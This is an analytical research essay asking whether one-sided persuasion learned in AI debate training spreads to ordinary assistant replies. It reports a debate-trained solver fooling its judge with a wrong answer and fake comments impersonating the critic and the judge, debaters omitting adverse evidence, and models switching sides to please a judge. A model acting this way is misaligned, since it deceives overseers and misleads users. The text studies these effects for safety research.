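# Whether persuasive behavior learned in debate training stays tied to the debate format and the assigned role

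## The debater's prompt and the ordinary assistant turn

Debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two copies of a model argue for competing answers, a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner, and training rewards the winning copy. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers have since used it to train language models.

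A model in debate training gets a lot of practice at persuasion, always in a recognizable setting with rules, an opponent, a judge and usually a side to defend. The same model can later be used to answer someone who asks about a drug or a mortgage and has not agreed to hear a sales pitch. Its persuasive habits might be limited to the debate setting, or they might also appear in those answers.

### How the game works

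In the version Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. The debate is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

In one example debate, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point that a person can check, rather than survey everything relevant to Alaska and Bali.

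The scheme assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues present as a claim to test. If it holds, a debater facing an equally strong opponent does best by being honest, and enough practice should push both copies toward honesty. Under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!", they reply that making debate less competitive seems to make things worse, because two debaters who are both rewarded for appearing honest can collude on a consistent pair of lies.

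In the 2018 design, debaters choose their own answers, and may even choose the same one, so the rules don't force anyone to defend a falsehood. After training, the debate is no longer needed, and the model can simply answer the user's question. The method therefore depends on some effects of training carrying over to ordinary use, and its designers hoped that honest answering would. Confining every effect of training to debate would keep salesmanship out of ordinary answers, but it would also keep out the honesty.

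### Four ways to change what a model does

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on example inputs and outputs so that it learns to imitate the outputs. Preference training uses pairs of outputs for the same input, with one marked as better, and makes the better one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring process assigns each a reward, and training makes the high-scoring kind more frequent. All three methods change the model's weights. A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It leaves the weights unchanged and affects the model only during that conversation.

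*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning and used the same weights for both roles.

### Inside a debater prompt

Arnesen and colleagues published the prompt they give their debaters, so readers can see the exact context in which the behavior is learned. Their questions test reading comprehension of short stories. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the question and the speeches, including any quoted passages. Unlike Irving and colleagues, they assign the answers. One debater gets the correct answer and the other gets the wrong answer that human annotators found most tempting, so the model defends a false answer half the time.

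The prompt opens with the rules, under which two debaters argue for a fixed number of rounds before a judge who cannot see the story. It then gives the model a name and describes it as "an intelligent AI with the goal of winning the debate." The full story follows, then the question, then which debater will defend each answer. In the second round, the prompt also includes both debaters' first-round speeches. The last lines repeat the model's task of defending one answer and attacking the other.

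The first-round prompt is repetitive, mentioning the goal of winning three times and the assigned answer three times. A model could learn to condition its behavior on any of these features, or a mix of them, and good debating performance would look the same in each case. Arnesen and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompt during training, but not its meaning, so that the model would not depend on exact phrasing. The effective cue is therefore probably something like "I am in a debate" rather than a particular string of words. Varying the wording also makes it more likely that a loosely similar situation will trigger the behavior.

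One of their questions is "What did he want to ask his girlfriend?" The story's narrator has been rehearsing marriage proposals to Linda, in a society where couples can contract a temporary, childless marriage. One debater has to argue for "To live with him for awhile" and the other for "To marry him forever." In a transcript from the fully trained model, the first debater quotes a rehearsed line, "Will you be provisionally mine?" The second quotes the narrator's private admission that he loved Linda in more than a temporary way. Both debaters cite real evidence but give the judge a lopsided account of the story.

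Suppose a student pastes the same story into a chatbot and asks the same question. A helpful reply would explain that the narrator planned to propose something temporary but privately felt more than that. A model that carried over its debate habits would pick one reading and leave out the quotation that counts against it. The table compares the model's input in the two situations.

| Cue | In the debater prompt | In the student's question |
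|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | Players, rounds, what the judge can see | Gone |
| Speaker name | A debater's name | Gone |
| Goal of winning | Stated three times | Gone |
| Assigned answer | "To live with him for awhile" | Gone, unless the student asks for the case for one reading |
| Opponent's answer | "To marry him forever" | Gone, unless the student mentions both readings |
| Background text | The whole story | Still there |
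| Earlier speeches | One from each debater, in round two | Gone, though a student who objects to the first reply supplies something similar |
| A question with two plausible answers | Yes | Still there |

An ordinary assistant turn (a reply to a user, with no debate format, assigned side or request to persuade) can still have the same subject matter as a training debate. If the student writes "make the best case that he wanted to marry her," the request effectively assigns a side again, so a one-sided reply is what the student asked for and the turn is no longer ordinary. A message like "my friend thinks he wanted to marry her forever, but I'm not sure" is harder to classify. It doesn't ask for advocacy, but it involves a dispute, a rival answer and an absent opponent. If debate habits carry over at all, they seem likely to show up in replies to questions like this.

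How much a debater's prompt differs from an ordinary assistant turn also depends on the experiment. In the setup of Kenton and colleagues, the debater called Alice gets a mathematics problem and no assigned answer. Alice's prompt mentions an opponent, Bob, who will scrutinize the work, a judge who may be less capable than Alice, and a reward for winning. Without those few sentences, the prompt is a problem that any student might type in. Bob's role is further from everyday use, since Bob only reviews someone else's solution in front of a judge. The two roles share weights, so a habit that training instills through Bob's critiques could in principle show up in Alice's solutions, or in responses to prompts that assign neither role.

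### Gate and spread

Two quantities describe what training has done. A gate is a learned dependence of a behavior on a cue: the behavior is frequent when the cue is present and rare when it is absent. Spread is the rise, caused by training, in how often the behavior appears when the training cues are absent. In terms of rates:

- size of the gate = rate after training with the cue − rate after training without it
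- spread = rate after training without the cue − rate before training without it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives one-sided answers to 5% of ordinary questions on disputed subjects before debate training and 12% afterward. Under the debater prompt, the trained model gives one-sided answers 90% of the time. The behavior is mostly tied to the prompt, since the rate is 78 points lower on ordinary questions. But training still raised the rate on ordinary questions by 7 points, more than doubling it and adding 70,000 one-sided answers per million questions.

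The gate alone is not enough to determine the spread, which also requires a measurement from before training. Another model might also score 90% and 12% after training but have started at 12% on ordinary questions. It would have the same gate but a spread of zero.

A fourth useful number is the rate under the debater prompt before any debate training. Arnesen and colleagues include transcripts from the original Llama-3-8B, the small open model they started from. It already argues its assigned side when the prompt tells it to, and tends to begin "Ladies and gentlemen, esteemed judge." Suppose this earlier rate was 85%, which is also an invented figure.

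| Invented rates of one-sided answers | Before debate training | After debate training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 5% | 12% |
| Debater prompt | 85% | 90% |

On these figures, the gate was 80 points wide before debate training and 78 points wide afterwards, so debate training did not create it. The model had already learned to follow instructions, and an instruction to argue one side produces one-sided text. Debate training added 5 points inside the game and 7 points outside it. A wide gate in a trained debater is therefore weak evidence that the behavior learned in debate training is well contained.

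Almost any further training can shift a model's style a little. To conclude that debate training caused the 7 points, an experimenter would want a comparison model that had the same amount of training on text without advocacy.

### Skill, tendency and willingness

The example so far has counted one-sided answers, but other effects of debate training could also carry over. A trained debater might become better at changing minds when it tries to, try more often without being asked, or become more willing to argue for claims it believes are false. These effects need different tests, and a model could show one without the others.

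The tendency to attempt persuasion is the easiest to count. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, define an attempt as content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. They ignore success because an argument that fails on one listener may work on another, particularly when a system can easily produce arguments at scale. They used a second language model to label each reply as an attempt or not. But the system prompt in their tests instructs the model to persuade, so the tests measure compliance with that instruction.

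In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) removed that instruction to see what a model does without it. In one example, a simulated user says that freshly squeezed juice tastes no better than bottled. The original model gives some points in favor of each. A version they had fine-tuned on persuasive writing tells the user that the taste of fresh juice is "simply unparalleled." This reply counts as an attempt to persuade, whether or not it changes the user's mind.

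Persuasive skill has to be measured on listeners, preferably human ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants discussed a question of public policy, finance or health with the model, and the researchers recorded changes in their beliefs and in what they were prepared to do, such as commit money. One system prompt instructed the model to use specific manipulative techniques in pursuit of a hidden goal. Another gave it the hidden goal but no techniques, and told it not to deceive. A control group read information cards instead. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much participants changed.

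That is decent evidence for distinguishing tendency from skill. The share of one-sided replies could stay at 5% through debate training while those replies became more convincing, and a count wouldn't show the change. The evidence is less useful as a baseline for ordinary conversation, because in both model conditions Gemini had a system prompt specifying which side to push. Even the lower manipulation rate therefore comes from a model instructed to persuade.

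Some of this carry-over would be useful. Debating skill includes finding the passage in a story that settles a question, and the student would welcome that. The carry-over becomes a problem when the model leaves out a passage that supports a different answer.

Willingness to argue a falsehood is harder to measure, because a model can defend a wrong answer that it believes is right. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) object that most debate experiments treat defending the incorrect answer as lying. They tried to measure belief first by asking four models about 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, five times each, then rewording the questions and keeping the 145 on which every model's position stayed the same. The models then argued both sides before an AI judge.

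All four models defended positions they had earlier rejected, with no special training to do so. They won more often when arguing for what they had said they believed, but when another model compared individual arguments side by side, it rated those that went against the speaker's stated view as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues concede that their measure of belief is fairly weak, and asking a model the same question five times may capture little more than a stable habit of answering. Even without a better measure, the results show that models from several companies will argue against their own usual answer when a debate requires it.

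So the willingness exists before debate training and already depends on the role. Training might loosen that dependence, because it often makes a debater argue against its own pick. With two answers, each assigned half the time, this happens in half its debates, however good its picks are. In some of those debates, the debater is defending the correct answer. When Arnesen and colleagues let their fine-tuned debater choose which answer to defend, it chose the correct one only 66% of the time. On about a third of the questions, then, its own pick was wrong, and defending the correct answer meant arguing against that pick.

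A change of this kind would be difficult to detect in ordinary use. In a debate, an experimenter can compare the model's speech with its answer to a direct question. In an ordinary assistant turn, the debate training may have affected the direct answer itself, so the experimenter needs other evidence of the model's beliefs.

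## Why a behavior trained under a cue might stay behind it or spread

Debate training rewards a model only for what it does in debates. A model that is one-sided only when given a debater prompt, and otherwise answers as it did before training, earns the same reward as an equally good debater that is one-sided with everybody. The reward therefore doesn't favor either model. The same is true of many models in between, such as one that is one-sided in debates and whenever a user mentions a disagreement.

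D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on fresh data of the training kind. Such models can behave very differently on other data. D'Amour and colleagues retrained systems for medical imaging, language processing and other tasks, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets details like the network's starting weights. Systems with equivalent test scores diverged on inputs designed to test them in other ways. This happened because the training data lacked the information needed to single out one solution, not because the data was misleading.

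Debate data lack it too. If one trained debater shows little spread, a second training run with another seed might still give a different result.

Reward training often includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which might seem to settle the matter. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, write out the standard version. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

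E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y a response, r the reward and π₀ the starting model. KL divergence measures how far apart the two models' output probabilities are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The best policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Each response keeps its old probability, scaled up or down according to its reward. This holds separately for each prompt, and only for prompts that occur in training. If a language model were a lookup table with one row per prompt, debate training would change only the debate rows, and the behavior would not spread. But a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so changing its responses to some prompts also changes its responses to others. How much those change depends on the biases of the network and the training algorithm, meaning their tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others.

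### What the prompt already elicits

In Arnesen and colleagues' work, a debater prompt drew much of the debating behavior from a Llama model that had not yet been trained to debate. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to reduce the difference between its output and the training data, and with the debater prompt that difference is small from the start.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, use this reasoning to explain why an inoculation prompt (a training-time instruction that requests or permits an unwanted behavior) makes the behavior rarer once the instruction is removed. While the instruction is present, the model is under less pressure to change in general. A debater prompt also requests the behavior that training rewards, although debate researchers don't write it as an inoculation.

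Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same short title, put the idea into an equation. Their notation is as follows:

- T(M, C) is how strongly model M shows a trait T in context C.
- M₀ is the model before training.
- C₀ is the neutral context, and C_s is the same task with an instruction s added. For debate, these would be an ordinary question and the same question inside a debater prompt.
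- O is the training signal, and T*(O) is the level of the trait that agrees with it best.
- M_{C_s,O} is the model after training in context C_s.

They assume that training brings the trait all the way to T*(O) in the context where it takes place. They then define a carry-over factor k, which is the change in the neutral context divided by the change in the training context:

k = [T(M_{C_s,O}, C₀) − T(M₀, C₀)] / [T(M_{C_s,O}, C_s) − T(M₀, C_s)]

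Together these give

T(M_{C_s,O}, C₀) − T(M₀, C₀) = k · (T*(O) − T(M₀, C_s))

The left side is the spread, which equals the carry-over factor times the distance between the training target and the level the prompt already elicits.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the prompt can matter. Suppose the target is one-sided answers 90% of the time, k is 0.5, and the untrained model is one-sided on 10% of ordinary questions and 70% of debater prompts. The spread is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.1, so the rate on ordinary questions rises from 10% to 20%. If the debater prompt is replaced with one that is just as recognizable but elicits no extra one-sidedness, the spread becomes 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4, and the rate on ordinary questions rises to 50%. The spread is smaller with the debater prompt because that prompt already elicits much of the target behavior, so training changes the weights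 less.

The protection ends when training pushes the behavior past the level the prompt elicits. The table gives the spread in percentage points for different starting levels and targets, again with k = 0.5.

| One-sided answers the prompt elicits before training | Target 70% | Target 90% | Target 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| 70% | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| 90% | −10 | 0 | 5 |

In the negative entry, the prompt elicits more of the behavior than training reinforces, so training reduces the behavior and ordinary answers become more balanced. Wichers and colleagues saw one such case when they tested the equation.

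A rate can't go above 100%, but persuasive skill has no such ceiling. A prompt can instruct a model to argue for Bali, but it can't supply arguments the model is unable to find. If debate training makes a model far more convincing than any prompt would, the distance in the equation is large, and so is the spread in skill. The training could therefore barely change the model's tendency to persuade while making it much better at persuading whenever it tries.

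The value of k also matters. To estimate it, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on responses with two traits, such as playfulness and brevity, under an instruction that asked for only one of them. They did this for four combinations of traits and instructions, each time rating the model on eight traits with and without the instruction. Across the 32 comparisons, k was consistently close to 1, and a little lower where the changes were large.

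With k at 1, the debater in the example would go from 10% to 30% on ordinary questions and from 70% to 90% under the prompt. The gap between the two contexts would be 60 points both before and after training, so all of it would come from the prompt's initial effect and none from the model learning to tell the contexts apart.

That estimate is probably a poor guide to debate. The test used a one-line instruction such as "Write a playful response," while a debater prompt adds rules, names, an opponent and a transcript. Wichers and colleagues expect k to fall below 1 where learning generalizes weakly, and they keep their prompts simple for that reason. A long, unusual debater prompt might be better at keeping the behavior tied to the prompt. But they also report from preliminary experiments that protection may weaken with more training steps, perhaps because training overrides the model's original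 understanding of the prompt.

The equation also fits imitation better than reward training, because imitation has a fixed target. Bhalla and colleagues extend the argument to preference training, where the model should have only the rest of the signal to learn if a prompt already accounts for a trait. Their formula alone doesn't guarantee this, because a given reward multiplies the odds of a response by the same factor whatever the starting odds, even when the prompt has already raised them.

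The head start should also help for a more practical reason. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from differences in reward among its own outputs. If 98 of every 100 speeches are already one-sided, there are few balanced speeches to compare them with, so training has little opportunity to reinforce one-sidedness itself. It can still reinforce whatever distinguishes winning one-sided speeches from losing ones, which might be better evidence or more skillful omission.

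Reinforcement learning may also favor containment because it works with outputs that the model already produces, which tends to lead to a solution close to the starting model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that had no penalty for drift, training a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At the same score on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their performance on unrelated benchmarks. How much a model forgot depended on its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task alone.

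If persuasion follows the same pattern, a debater trained by reinforcement learning should carry less persuasive behavior outside debates than one trained to imitate other people's speeches. But Shenfeld and colleagues measured lost skills, and a model could keep all its mathematical ability and still become pushier. Also, unlike in a mathematics problem, a debater's opponent improves along with it, so the model may never reach a point where it has solved the task and can stop drifting.

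### Why the broad solution may be easier to learn

Research on narrow fine-tuning gives more reason to expect the behavior to spread. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave harmfully in many other areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared a broad solution to this kind of training, in which the model misbehaves generally, with a narrow one, in which it misbehaves only on the training topic. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as showing that the two have distinct representations inside the model and that fine-tuning arrives at the broad one by default. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the broad solution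 was also much easier to reach on measures of efficiency and stability. One plausible reason is that the narrow solution requires the model to learn when to misbehave, in addition to the misbehavior itself.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for a narrower solution themselves. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for the size of the training steps, in the hope that one run would fit the training data as well as the others but behave better on other questions. No run did so by a meaningful margin, and the apparent differences shrank as they asked more test questions. In most of their runs across several models and datasets, a closer fit to the training data went with more misalignment on other questions.

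The search covered one model and one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs may have ended up at the same solution. It still complements the work on underspecification, because training can keep producing similar solutions even when the data permit many.

This evidence is weaker for debate than it first looks. The prompts in the insecure-code examples are ordinary requests for code. They don't ask for bad code, so the untrained model rarely writes it on purpose and has to learn nearly all of the behavior. In the equation, this means a long distance to the target and a high k. Debate training might have an equally high k, but the distance is shorter because the prompts ask for one-sided argument and the untrained model usually provides it.

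A trained behavior can also spread to some prompts more than others. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that a change learned on training prompts carries over more to another prompt the more similarly the model represented the two before fine-tuning. When they measured similarity using the model's internal state at the last token of each prompt, prompts with more similar states did change in more similar ways. The states that test questions produced before fine-tuning also predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how aligned the model's answers were afterward.

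*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) points out that similarity in wording is not enough on its own to predict what will bring back an inoculated behavior. Similarity inside the model can differ from similarity in wording. A message about a quarrel with a friend shares few words with a debater prompt, but the model may represent both as disputes. If so, debate habits would be more likely to appear in a reply to that message than in a reply about boiling eggs.

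### Evidence about the assistant's character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains broad generalization in terms of character. From initial training on large amounts of text, a language model learns to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, who answers users. On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious than someone who writes good code. Training on such examples therefore makes the Assistant more like that person, even in conversations unrelated to code.

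Thousands of examples of a debater leaving out quotations that hurt its case could similarly be evidence that the Assistant is manipulative. But the prompt can change what an example is evidence of. Marks and colleagues contrast praising a child for bullying with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The child in the play learns to act. A debater prompt makes it fairly clear that the model is also playing a role, and plenty of fair-minded people in debating societies argue whichever side they are assigned.

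How completely the role explains the behavior matters a great deal because training repeats it so often. Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of their view, in which fine-tuning works like updating probabilities on evidence. They consider this version somewhat too strong, but it allows a rough calculation with invented numbers.

A debater role that explains almost all of a model's one-sidedness may still leave enough unexplained to matter. Suppose the Assistant starts with a 1% chance of being manipulative, and that a manipulative character gives one-sided answers to 80% of ordinary questions and a fair-minded one to 5%. One such answer multiplies the odds that the Assistant is manipulative by 16, which raises the probability to about 14%. Under a debater prompt, these rates might be 99% and 95%, so a single one-sided speech raises the odds by only 4%. A hundred independent speeches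 would multiply them by about 62 and raise the probability from 1% to 38%. If the role explained the behavior completely, both characters would behave identically in debates, and the probability would stay at 1% however long training lasted. Real training speeches are far from independent, so the 38% is not a forecast.

Being assigned a side explains why a model defends a wrong answer, but not why it invents a quotation, unless the instruction to win covers that too. The explanation is also weaker when debaters choose their own answers, as in the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, because no assignment explains why a model picks a falsehood it expects to win with. By this reasoning, assigning sides could do less damage to the Assistant's character than letting models choose, even though it forces them to defend wrong answers.

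Training might also make a model more persuasive without changing any of its personas. Marks and colleagues describe a possible "router," a simple mechanism that selects which persona the model presents. Training a model to keep users engaged could produce a router that picks the most engaging persona, even if none of the personas has engagement as a goal. A router learned in debate training would pick the most convincing persona, and might keep doing so when there is no judge. This is speculative, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior is explained by its personas.

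### Two components at once

Training can tie a behavior to a cue and also spread it beyond that cue. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning improves a model's fit to the training data partly by shifting its tendencies in all contexts, which they call the unconditional component. In their account, fine-tuning also teaches the model tendencies tied to features of the training context, such as a code template, which they call the conditional component.

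In one example, GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, or 65% when the prompts evoked coding. The original model gave almost none, so fine-tuning raised the rate by about 20 points even without the coding cue, and the cue added another 45.

Dubiński and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about why some common remedies, such as mixing in harmless data, can remove the unconditional component but leave part of the conditional one. Underspecification may again be part of the reason. Adding ordinary conversations means that training scores the model on them, but it still leaves out most prompts between a casual question and the original cue.

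The behavior tied to the cue also spreads across subjects. When the cue is present, the models give harmful advice and endorse extreme views on subjects far from their training data. Similarly, a user who happens to recreate enough of the debate format might get one-sided medical advice from a model that has only debated short stories.

### Predictions for debate

These arguments lead to different expectations about a trained debater.

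| Argument | On ordinary questions | Distinctive sign |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt already elicits the behavior | Little change in one-sidedness, more in persuasive skill | Spread grows if researchers weaken the prompt and keep the same target |
| The broad solution is easier to learn | More one-sidedness, even on subjects the model never debated | Spread keeps growing as the model fits its training better |
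| Training is evidence about character | Changes in related traits, such as honesty | More spread when debaters choose their own answers |
| The role explains the behavior | Hardly any change | Debate habits return when a user assigns a similar role, such as a lawyer |
| Fine-tuning has two components | A modest rise | A much larger rise on questions that resemble a debate |

An informative experiment would train two debaters to the same rate of one-sidedness, one with a full debater prompt and the other with a weaker prompt that never mentions winning or an assigned side. Both the elicitation argument and the character argument imply that one-sidedness would spread more from the weaker prompt, but they have different implications for traits the training didn't target. In the equation from Wichers and colleagues, each trait depends on its own numbers, so if training leaves flattery unchanged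 under the debater prompt, flattery should also stay the same in ordinary answers. If training works by changing the Assistant's character, flattery could rise along with one-sidedness.

Low rates of persuasive behavior on plainly ordinary questions would fit both the role account and the two-component account. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would need questions that resemble a debate without assigning a role, like the student's message about a friend who reads the story differently. If the role explains the behavior, the answer should stay balanced, because nobody has asked the model to take a side.

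## Experiments that trained models to debate

Several research teams have trained language models on debate games. Almost everything they measured happened inside the game, such as which side won, how often the judge reached the right verdict and whether a solution was correct. None counted persuasion attempts in ordinary assistant turns. The experiments do show which habits the games reward and how closely those habits follow the assigned role.

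### Learning to win from an assigned side

Arnesen and colleagues trained their debater in two stages. First, they used supervised fine-tuning to train a version of Llama-3-8B to imitate 2,574 debate speeches. Human debaters wrote 564 of them, and GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model, produced the other 2,010 by drafting 32 versions of each speech and keeping the best. They also mixed in 1,716 ordinary instruction examples so that the model would not forget how to follow instructions. These examples made up 40% of the data and may have limited any spread of persuasive behavior beyond debate, but they did not train a version without them for comparison.

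In the second stage, the model learned from its own speeches. It debated a copy of itself, and one side wrote two alternative speeches at each of its turns. The debate continued separately from each alternative. At the end of every branch, a judge model, another copy of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, gave its confidence in each side. A speech's reward was the judge's average confidence in the speaker's side across the branches that followed from it. Two rounds of this produced about 15,000 pairs of speeches, all from debates.

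For a pair of speeches y₁ and y₂ with rewards r₁ and r₂, training tries to make two quantities equal:

target preference = σ(γ · (r₁ − r₂))

model's preference = σ(β · log{[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] / [π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)]})

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model after the first stage. Arnesen and colleagues set γ to 7 and β to 0.5. If the judge ends up 80% confident in the debater's side after one speech and 60% after the other, the target preference is σ(1.4), or about 80%. The model reaches this target when its odds of giving the first speech rather than the second are e^2.8, or about 16, times what they were under π₀.

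Both speeches in a pair answer the same debater prompt and defend the same side, so training mostly favors better advocacy over worse and rarely favors advocacy over a balanced account. If the elicitation argument is right, this should change the model's skill more than its tendency to take sides.

The model got better at winning debates during training. Arnesen and colleagues estimate that the first-stage model would win 31% of debates against the other versions saved during training, and the final model 67%. Head to head, the final model beat the first-stage model 82.5% of the time. The judge's verdicts also became 4 percentage points more accurate on 433 questions from outside the training data, although no reward depended on the verdict being right. They did not test whether the model takes sides when nobody asks it to, and they ran no tests in ordinary assistant turns.

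Comparing speeches for the same side also cancels out any initial advantage that side has, such as the one Carro and colleagues found when untrained debaters defended their own prior opinion. That advantage suggests that models argue better for what they believe, but the judge may explain part of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate, and it chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of its verdicts, regardless of who was arguing. If Haiku tends to share the debaters' opinions, a debater defending its own opinion starts with an advantage. That would also help explain why a different judge, comparing single arguments, preferred the ones that went against the debater's opinion.

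Carro and colleagues also let the models pick a side after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to clash with the model's own opinion. The models often switched to the side that the judge seemed likely to favor, but they rarely switched without a description. Expecting an opponent had no consistent effect. It made the two OpenAI models switch more often and the models from Anthropic and Google switch less often.

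This matters for debate games in which the model chooses its own answer, as in the original proposal by Irving and colleagues. Such a model could earn reward by working out what the judge already thinks and agreeing with it. Assigning the model a side removes that option. The habit would also reappear easily in conversations that have little in common with a debate, since ordinary users often reveal their opinions.

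### What an opponent changes

Arnesen and colleagues trained a second set of models as consultants. Each consultant argued for an assigned answer to a judge, with no opponent, and the answer was wrong half the time. Debate and consultancy training used similar data and the same judge but led to different behavior.

| Change during preference training | Debaters | Consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the training judge | From 31% to 67% of debates against other versions | From 36% to about 50% of verdicts |
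| Judge's accuracy | Up 4 points | No clear change |
| Words quoted from the story | Up 96% | Down 70%, though barely significant |
| Correlation between success with the training judge and with an untrained one | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The consultants also became repetitive. By the end, 98% of the material they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first.

The last row of the table comes from showing the same models' arguments to GPT-4o, which had no training as a debate judge. The correlation of 0.98 for debaters means that versions that did better with one judge almost always did better with the other. The correlation was much weaker for consultants, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of one judge. Debaters seem to have learned more general ways of arguing, and their heavier use of quotations suggests that some of these were useful.

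General persuasive skill doesn't depend on one judge's weaknesses, so it could affect more people if a model also used it outside debates. But the correlation covers only a change of judge, while the rules, the assigned side and the opponent stayed the same, so it isn't evidence of how the debater would answer a user. Both judges were also OpenAI models and may have shared some weaknesses.

Consultancy is closer than debate to an ordinary conversation, since one model speaks and nobody argues back. Arnesen and colleagues treat it as a simplified version of training from human feedback, the usual way to make a chatbot helpful. Consultancy also has fewer distinctive format cues. If such cues keep a behavior tied to its training format, the unhelpful habits that consultants learned in this experiment may be more likely than the debaters' habits to carry over to other settings.

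In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an even sharper contrast in mathematics. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. In the baseline, the solver, Alice, wrote a solution and earned reward if the judge accepted it. In the debate version, a critic, Bob, could attack the solution before the judge decided. A third version replaced the judge with a check against the correct answer.

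At their best, models trained by debate solved 74.7% of held-out problems, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for the model trained on verified answers. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the other two. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the later results, in which the baseline's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because Alice was getting better at fooling the judge. When Bob took part, accuracy leveled off near its peak.

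In one baseline solution, Alice fooled the judge with a wrong answer to a counting problem. A boss drops nine numbered letters onto a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Alice got 128 by assuming that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. After reaching 128, Alice added imaginary comments from Bob, who found no flaws, and from a judge who called the logic clean, and the real judge accepted the solution.

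Alice wrote comments impersonating the judge or Bob in about 90% of baseline solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Late in debate training, Alice no longer did this, but still relied on shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

Alice's first turn is the closest thing in this literature to an ordinary assistant turn. It contained less salesmanship after debate training than after training against the same judge without a critic. A developer who would otherwise train against a judge alone might therefore get a less pushy model by adding debate. However, this comparison doesn't measure whether persuasive behavior spreads beyond the debate format, and even the baseline solver had the debate wording in its prompt.

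Another of their results suggests that persuasive habits could carry over easily to new subjects. The model trained on verified answers earned much less reward on held-out problems than on its training problems, while the gap was much smaller for models trained with a judge. This difference was larger when the models trained on only a fifth of the problems. Kenton and colleagues conclude that convincing a judge generalizes more easily than solving problems correctly, perhaps because a judge's weaknesses are the same from one question to the next while each problem requires different mathematics. The held-out problems were still competition mathematics presented to a judge, so the finding covers new questions but not new settings, although a trick that works on any question is unlikely to stay limited to the questions used in training.

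### One set of weights in two roles

In the two-turn game, Alice and Bob share the same weights, which are updated on batches that contain about half Alice's solutions and half Bob's critiques. The judge votes eight times on each solution. If six votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.

Bob learned two main strategies. One was to point out where Alice had skipped steps or made unjustified claims, which the judge found convincing. The other was to nitpick the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers were meant to be real or complex. Nitpicking seldom won a majority of the votes, but it sometimes won a few, and each vote added to Bob's reward. Bob often conceded that a solution was correct early in training, but rarely did so by the end.

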